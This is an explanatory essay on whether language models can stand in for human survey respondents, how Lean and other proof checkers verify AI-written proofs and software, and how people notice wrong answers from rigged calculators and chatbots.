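People who run opinion surveys want to know what people think, right or wrong, including people who are confused, stubborn or in a hurry. A simulated respondent who gives better answers than the real ones is no use to them. When researchers ask a language model to answer in place of people, its answers have to vary as people's do and change in response to the same things.

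Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Each prompt describes a person, such as an American woman over 40, then gives some material to react to, followed by the questionnaire. A researcher who wants 500 participants sends 500 such prompts. Social scientists call the result a *silicon sample*. Collecting one is much cheaper and faster than recruiting people, and companies such as Ipsos and Qualtrics already sell synthetic respondents, according to Cummins (2025) in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

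Some early results were impressive, at least for averages. Cummins cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 survey experiments. Its estimates of 476 treatment effects (the average differences the experimenters' changes made) correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. In another study, by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95.

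### Why a matching average is not enough

In an invented example, four people rate a proposed tax on sugary drinks from 0 to 100, then rate it again a month later.

| Respondent | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Farid | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Grace | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| Hugo | 85 | 75 | 80 |

The eight ratings average 50 and have a variance of 525, which is the sum of the within-person and between-person variances. Each person's ratings lie 5 points either side of that person's average, so the within-person variance is 25. The four personal averages lie 30, 10, 10 and 30 points from 50, so the between-person variance is 500.

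Suppose a model gets the same question eight times and answers 45 four times and 55 four times. Its average is also 50, but its variance is only 25. A pollster estimating the share of people who would rate the tax above 70 would get 25% from the people's answers and 0% from the model's.

Repeated runs of one model resemble one person answering repeatedly, because every run starts from the same probabilities. In this example, the model reproduces the within-person variance exactly but none of the disagreement between people. A higher temperature might widen the spread of its answers, but this would only simulate one person who is less consistent. In the table, people's first ratings predict their second ones, with a correlation of 0.92, whereas one run of the model would not help predict the next, however widely the runs varied. To get between-person variance, researchers have to describe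 a different person in each prompt and hope that the answers differ as those people's would.

The spread can matter even to someone who only cares about the group as a whole. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models. In such a model, a hundred people in a square might each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, each person who joins prompts the next, until everyone is protesting. The average threshold is 49.5, and if everyone had that threshold, nobody would start.

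### Identical ratings and misplaced spread

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) shows how little a model's answers can vary. The study used 60 sentences about people doing things that require ability, half with the word "even" and half with "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. On a scale from 1 to 5, 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rated the ability of the person in each sentence. The model rated every sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale, at temperature 1.

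People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" sentences and 4.31 for "only" sentences. Llama's ratings differed in the same direction, averaging 1.41 for "even", but all 2,400 of its ratings for "only" were 5. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, its answers varied very little at temperatures up to 2. Raising the temperature adds little variation when one token has nearly all the probability.

In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) had 217 British participants and 12 models rate pairs of tweets such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". Participants and models rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer was, from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. About 22 people judged each item, and each model judged it the same number of times. The table gives the standard deviation of the answers to each item, averaged across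 items.

| Respondents | Formality | Carefulness | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 years |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 years |

Nguyen and Rosseel point out that asking a model 22 times is more like asking one person 22 times than asking 22 people. The table shows that 22 runs are a poor substitute for 22 people. It doesn't show that GPT-5 is steadier than an individual, because no participant rated the same tweet twice.

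The models' answers varied too little, and the items on which a model's answers varied most were mostly not the ones that divided people. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the model's standard deviations and people's ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. Stretching the models' answers to widen their spread would therefore exaggerate disagreement on the wrong items.

The same study shows how easily average ratings can correlate with people's. GPT-5's did so at 0.85, but a simple program that rated every oddly spelled tweet 0 or 1 and every normal one 99 or 100 reached 0.72. Nguyen and Rosseel then compared how much each odd spelling changed the rating, which varied a good deal from tweet to tweet. On this measure, GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.52 and the simple program's to about zero.

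Wu and colleagues give an example from a game in which everyone picks a number and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, and someone who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22. GPT-4's answers peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it picked the numbers in between much less often than people do. A researcher who compared only the peaks would have concluded that the simulation worked.

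Researchers often don't check whether language models' answers vary as much as people's. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human data. All 14 compared averages, but only nine looked at variance, and seven of those found less variance in the simulated data than in the human data.

### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reason to doubt that a researcher could get a varied sample by asking many models and counting each as one respondent. They sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with much the same meaning have a similarity close to 1.

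The average similarity between responses from a single model was above 0.8 for 79 percent of requests. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Most of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

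A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that. They measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median of about 0.7, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than this new baseline, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

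Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if a thousand people had to complete "as busy as a …", most would presumably say "bee". Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This is a growing problem for comparisons between models and people. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, among 250 people taking a survey in the summer of 2025. The share of suspected users ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Language models could therefore have written most of the answers in a supposedly human sample from Mechanical Turk.

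Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors for time formed two groups. In 2,150 answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90 percent used the river, only 3 percent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. This corrects the description but still doesn't suggest that 43 models behave like 43 people. However, when Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics on their own set of models, the answers about time were among the least varied.

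### When a new word changes the meaning

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to the same things as people. They took 30 of the moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had agreed closely with people and changed their meaning by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded versions, and four models rate both, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

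| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closed the elevator door before an elderly *neighbor* / *mosquito* could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

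After the rewording, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points per scenario, GPT-4o mini's by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. The other two models' ratings changed by about 1.2 points, though often on different scenarios than people's did. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original wording to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording.

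The high correlations on the original wording were not strong evidence, because people rated 16 of the 30 original acts clearly good and the other 14 clearly bad. A program that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings. The rewordings were a much harder test because they moved many acts towards the middle of the scale.

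The four models are now old or small. Current models would very likely respond to the mosquito, so the experiment is weak evidence about them. But it shows how a model can pass a test on familiar material without responding to what people respond to. That matters to a psychologist running a new experiment, who needs answers about unfamiliar material.

One of the four models, Centaur, was built for this purpose. Binz and colleagues made it in 2025 by training Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They said it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". On the reworded scenarios, its answers correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.64 for plain Llama, so the extra training made no visible difference. About thirty scenarios are enough to refute a claim about *any* experiment, but they are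 little evidence of how well Centaur predicts people in experiments more like those it was trained on.

Schröder and colleagues also report three objections by Bowers and colleagues, who argued that Centaur had not faced difficult tests, that it can behave implausibly because it lacks the limits of human cognition, and that nobody knows how to get a psychological theory out of it. The last objection matters for explaining the mind, but a market researcher who only wants to know which advert people will prefer could ignore it, though not the other two.

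Models' answers can also change in response to details that people would ignore. Cummins cites work by Sclar and colleagues and by Lutz and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's formatting had large effects on the output. Using bullet points in a survey would hardly change a person's political views. Not every such change affects models, though. Llama rated "only" well above "even" whether the scale ran left to right, right to left, or vertically.

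### 252 versions of one survey

Anyone who creates a silicon sample has to choose a model, a temperature, how much to tell it about each person and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Cummins tested how much these choices matter by simulating 85 real people in 252 ways. These people had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26.

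The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 gave one of the closest, 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher who tried only one of these settings could have reported a positive relationship, none, or a negative one.

Part of the problem is that 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the silicon samples were typically off by 0.26. By that measure, a typical silicon sample did about as well as a group of roughly 40 real people. But the versions that did best contained little or no information about the people they were supposed to simulate, so they can hardly have succeeded by simulating them.

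Cummins's second study, which used 500 people, revisited a well-known result. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 could reproduce the associations between Americans' answers to political and demographic questions, such as the one between church attendance and voting. The simulated associations correlated with the real ones at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 versions of the method, and the 53 that gave usable results produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the set, produced the best result, and newer models were not generally better.

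Most of these choices would have been easy to defend in advance. Cummins recommends picking the version that works best on half of the human data and then testing it on the other half, which still requires surveying real people first. The method worked fairly well in the study with 500 people, where the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. In the smaller study, the chosen version missed the target by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second.

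In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran one experiment with both GPT-4o and people, comparing ways for a program to learn a user's preferred style from the user's edits to its summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, two methods needed only one round of edits to beat a program that learned nothing, but then stopped improving. With 30 people, only one of the two improved over ten summaries, and most of that improvement may have come from tired participants who just deleted sentences. When the summaries were meant for children, GPT-4o's edited versions were nearly twice as long as people's and used a less varied vocabulary.

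The simulation would have misled a designer about these people, but the people weren't an ideal standard either. Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 who finished, for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged. GPT-4o's persistent editing may be closer to what a conscientious user would do. How good a participant that makes it depends on whether the product is for such users.

### A thousand people and their interviews

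The best evidence for simulated participants comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and views. Participants also completed surveys, a personality test, five games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again.

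Claude then had to imitate each person, given basic demographic facts, the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both the transcript and those answers. Park and colleagues scored it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. They withheld the answers to those questions and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

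| Prediction | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographic facts, the usual basis for silicon samples, Claude did about as well as guessing the most common answer for every person. It did much better when given the interview. Some of this improvement came from retrieval, since the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten even after the overlapping questions were removed. For about four in ten, they gave Claude a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

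### Correcting for people's own inconsistency

People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so it would be unfair to expect 100 percent from a simulation. The simplest correction is to divide the simulation's score by 79.5 percent. Claude's best score, 72.8 percent, is then 92 percent of people's own consistency.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same measure. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the retest a simulation closes. Of that 20.2-point gap, Claude closes 13.5 points, or two thirds, when given the interview and survey answers, and about a twentieth when given demographic facts.

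A simulation could score higher than 79.5 percent, because one that always gave a person's usual answer could match her answers better than she does herself on a retest. If all the questions were yes-or-no and everyone were equally consistent, a retest figure of 79.5 percent would mean that people give their usual answer 88 percent of the time. A simulation that knew everyone's usual answers would then score 88 percent, which leaves Claude more room to improve than if 79.5 percent were the maximum.

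For correlations there is a standard correction, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(people's retest correlation × simulation's repeat correlation)

On questions with ordered options, such as "very happy" to "not too happy", Claude's best simulation correlated with people's answers at 0.64, and people's first and second answers to the same question correlated at 0.76. Park and colleagues report a corrected figure of 0.74. The formula gives this result if the simulations' repeat correlation was about 0.98, since 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) is 0.74. The simulated people were therefore much more consistent than the real ones, so they also lacked some of the within-person variation.

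The corrected figure estimates how well Claude would match people's settled views if both answered consistently. It is still well below 1, so people's inconsistency explains only part of the mismatch, and Claude also gets some of their settled views wrong.

### How much of the human spread comes back

Prompts that ask for variety produce some. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent of classifiable answers. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The average person would be unlikely to produce startling imagery, so such a prompt may make the model's answers more varied without making them vary as people's answers do.

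Describing real people in detail helps more. With demographic facts, the standard deviation of Claude's simulated answers was 70 percent of the real one, which is about half the human variance. With interviews and survey answers, it was 87 percent, or about three quarters of the variance. GPT-4o, a much older model, showed little of this narrowing when it had only demographic facts, so newer models are not automatically better at this.

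The simulated answers also tracked political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants and 0.57 in the demographic simulation. The richer descriptions reduced it to 0.38.

A simulation of one particular person is often called a *digital twin*. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tend to resemble a generic respondent more than the person. Park and colleagues later confirmed this for twins made from demographic facts. These twins gave the same answer as a simulation given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and the same answer as the person only 61 percent of the time. Twins made from interviews and survey answers matched that simulation 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time.

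Training a model on human answers brings its answers closer still to people's. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The trained model matched 75.2 percent of a new person's answers, and the averages, spread and correlations of its answers were less distorted than Claude's. But this method requires human answers to the same questions the researcher wants to ask.

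None of this helped with the money games, in which players decide, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 0.27 when it was given demographic facts and 0.29 when it was given everything. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Claude's simulated players stayed too close to whatever earned the most money. The trained model reduced its error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

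### Replacing people or preparing a study

Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, traces the dispute over simulated participants to two views about using models that nobody fully understands. On one view, a good record of matching human data is enough to justify using them. On the other, we also need to know how they produce the match, because a flawed procedure can give correct results. This distinction between same output and same process matters in practice because researchers want answers that don't already exist, and a record of past matches only helps if the new question is similar to the old ones. Similar wording isn't enough, since Schröder and colleagues' scenarios used almost the same words as the originals but differed considerably in meaning.

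A team with twenty possible wordings of a question could try them all on a language model and test only the best three on people. If the selection is poor, the team loses some time, but the published answers still come from people. Harding and colleagues, whom Schröder and colleagues cite, therefore go a little too far in concluding that researchers would have to check every simulation against people, and so could simply use the people's answers.

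Simulations are a poor guide to how many people a study needs. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, Claude ranked the effects by size almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.92. But the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large even when Claude was given interviews and survey answers. With only demographic facts, it was 8.2 times too large, and in one experiment all 513 simulated people in one group chose an option that only 1 of 539 chose in the other. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people needed and would probably conclude that a real effect did not exist.

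## Mathematical proofs written by a model and checked by a program

A pollster needs simulated answers that resemble people's, but a mathematician who wants a theorem proved needs only a correct proof, even if no person would write it that way. A program can check whether the proof is correct. Proofs are therefore a good test of the critics' stronger premise, that only matching a competent person could justify relying on a tool.

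Mathematicians call such a program a proof checker or proof assistant. It is deterministic, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms or from earlier results. Lean, which dates from 2013, has become the most popular proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). People and language models write proofs for Lean as code. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the author (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes, 2026).

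### One tiny theorem

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses the theorem that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement, in which ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The other four lines are the proof. The line `intro h` assumes that *p* and *q* are true and names this assumption `h`, which leaves *q* ∧ *p* to prove. The next line splits that goal into two, first *q* and then *p*. The right half of `h` proves *q*, and the left half proves *p*. Lean then displays "No goals", because nothing remains to prove.

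Suppose a model wrote `exact h.left` in both of the last two lines. A tired reader could miss the mistake, but Lean would stop at the first of these lines and report that `h.left` proves *p* where the goal is *q*. The model can use that message to try another line. Persuasive wording doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, though it might sway an AI judge.

A theorem can be true even if the program rejects a proof of it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman shows a Lean proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. People have known this since antiquity, but Lean marks an error on line 14, at the step meant to show that the fraction's top and bottom have no common factor.

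### Long chains of steps

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) explains in *The Shape of Math To Come* that an unchecked proof from a language model is risky even if the model seldom makes mistakes, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a proof with *n* steps is sound with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37 percent for 100 steps and 0.004 percent for 1,000. The carrying errors in long sums compounded in the same way.

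With a checker, the model can make many attempts and keep one that passes. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is sound is 1 − (1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Steps in the proof | One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

If a model makes ten attempts at a 300-step proof, one sound attempt is enough, because the checker can identify it. Without a checker, the mathematician would not know which of the ten, if any, was sound. A majority vote wouldn't help, since sound attempts are rare here.

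If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to write a correct proof of 1,000 steps. But Lean checks every line, so the model can rewrite just the line that failed. Each step then takes 1/0.99, or about 1.01, attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about 1,010 attempts at single lines.

Real proofs are harder, because a line can be valid and still lead nowhere, and the model may be unable to find a step however often it tries. Copies of a model working together can also lose track of the project and stop cooperating effectively. This happened in Anthropic's early attempts to have dozens of copies of Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. The copies succeeded after researchers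 gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which. The finished proof took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines.

People also generate and check proofs, but much more slowly. A large prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took a year to repair it and published the first correct proof in 1995.

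### The proofs of 2026

Kontorovich imagined an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the one with an error and might still miss it. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formally checked proofs.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released something close to the output of the system he imagined. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts addressed 372 problems. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

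The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal version might contain errors. A year earlier, Kontorovich had used a misplaced minus sign as his example of how one slip can ruin a long proof. Three out of roughly 400 manuscripts without code is an error rate of just under 1 percent, close to the rate he imagined, but it counts only the errors found so far.

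The best-known checked proofs of the year concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for a three-by-three table of the numbers 1 to 9. Larger tables also have one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, so a table with twenty rows has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. Determinants have shortcuts that avoid nearly all of this work. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents have no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Specialists write this as VP ≠ VNP.

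Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, which Claude had found, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published another less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). 张 (2026) writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. The difference is harmless here because both proofs are good, whether or not a mathematician would have found either.

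Models can also prove facts about software. Programmers often look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. But even a four-byte input has 4.3 billion possible values, so fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of longer inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the tested code crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof checker, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had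 missed.

The guarantee applies only to 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that never crashes can also still compute the wrong thing. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a file-compression program that someone had proved correct in Lean and finding a bug in the runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

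### Does the statement mean what people think?

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. It cannot check whether that statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* does not equal *c<sup>n</sup>*. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

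That mistake would be noticed, because no proof of a false statement would pass the checker. Misstating a theorem so that it is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Kontorovich quotes a dialogue that the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagined in 2000, in which a mathematician asks a computer whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three of the form *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The computer says yes, taking *d* to be 0, and a proof checker would accept that answer.

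For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, but a reader could wrongly take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked the main result.

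Reading a theorem's statement can take seconds or weeks. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved the same statement as the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts check by hand. Xena describes a much harder case, a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the building blocks of symmetry. To understand its statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

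So people still have to use some judgement, as friends do when they split a restaurant bill with a calculator. This is much less work than checking 13 million lines of proof, but it requires someone who knows the theorem's intended meaning.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't *know* that a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That seems right for understanding a result, but it is a demanding standard for relying on one. As the Simons Foundation notes, no researcher can personally verify every result, so mathematicians have always relied on colleagues and referees for most of their subject. A program that checks every step is at least a more reliable authority than they are on whether the steps follow.

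Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a proof that nobody can follow is not much help with that. Anthropic compares checking a proof to checking a sum with a calculator, but also writes that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can understand. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favour a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A checked proof is enough for a programmer who only needs to know that a library won't crash, but a mathematician who wants to know why permanents are hard to compute also needs an explanation she can follow.

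### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

*But LLMs are not deterministic!* answers the complaint that language models are stochastic by arguing that all of engineering consists of combining unreliable components into reliable systems. For example, computers run several tasks at once in an unpredictable order, but programmers get predictable results by making tasks wait for each other where the order matters. With language models, developers can write detailed specifications, test the output and have the model try again when a test fails.

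Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can itself have bugs, and Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Bugs matter more when a model makes many attempts, because any unsound proof the kernel accepts counts as a success. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is sound and that the kernel wrongly accepts one unsound attempt in a thousand (the real figure is surely far lower). About half of the accepted proofs would then be wrong. If proofs also had to pass a second kernel with the same error rate but unrelated bugs, only about one accepted proof in a thousand would be wrong. Lean now comes with four additional kernels for this purpose. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's logic is consistent.

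The engineers' argument therefore deals well with randomness only where something detects the failures. The post concedes that detecting them is easiest in programming, where developers can run the code and compare the result with what they wanted. Most judgements that people might hand to a language model have no such test. For example, no procedure can sort twenty answers about a divided appeal into sound and unsound ones.

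A program may still be able to check parts of a judgement. It could confirm that every precedent in a draft ruling exists and that the damages add up, and these checks are worth running. But it could not check whether the ruling gave the most weight to the right precedent. If a court generated a hundred drafts and kept one that passed, its citations would be real, but its weighing of the arguments would be no better than in a draft picked at random.

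## What people do with wrong answers from calculators and chatbots

When no program can check an answer, a person has to catch any errors. If a tool is wrong with probability *e* and its user catches a share *d* of the errors, wrong answers get through at a rate of *e*(1 − *d*). A tool that errs once in a million answers is fairly safe even if its user catches no errors, but one that errs once in ten is safe only if its user catches nearly all of them. To estimate *d*, psychologists have rigged calculators and chatbots to give wrong answers.

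### A calculator that adds 15 percent

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) had 240 American students solve six maths problems with an on-screen calculator. For half of the students, the calculator added 15 percent to the answers to the third and fifth problems. It gave 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 − 1,942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. Repeating the calculation gave the same wrong answer. Some students saw only the numbers, while others read a short story about a grandmother's age or the cost of tuition per credit hour. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the right answer despite the display or repeated the calculation.

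Of the students who used the calculator, 20 of 94 became suspicious on the first rigged problem and 8 of 109 on the second. Only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator reported suspicion when the researchers asked for feedback at the end.

The researchers then piloted errors of 30, 60, 90 and 120 percent, and only the largest made students substantially more suspicious. In a second experiment with 120 students, the calculator therefore gave more than twice the right answer. This time 53 of 87 users became suspicious about the grandmother's age, which came to 114, but only 16 of 110 did when 6,766 ÷ 12 came to about 1,240. Some errors broke a basic rule instead of just being too large. When −9 × −7 came out negative, 58 percent of users became suspicious, but only 26 percent did when 0.5 × 0.9 came out as 3.45.

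The stories made students more suspicious of the calculator, but only when the errors were large. An answer of 114 is easier to doubt when it is supposed to be a grandmother's age. Across the experiments, larger errors made no significant difference to students who saw only numbers. Students who did better on a numeracy test were also more likely to become suspicious in all three experiments. A four-second delay before the calculator answered, which might have encouraged students to estimate, had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, students could win a $5 gift card for scoring well. They did better on the maths questions overall than the earlier groups, but were no more suspicious of the calculator.

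### An assistant that gives the tempting answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. They collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people across three experiments and a small extra online sample. Participants got seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to tempt people into wrong answers. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

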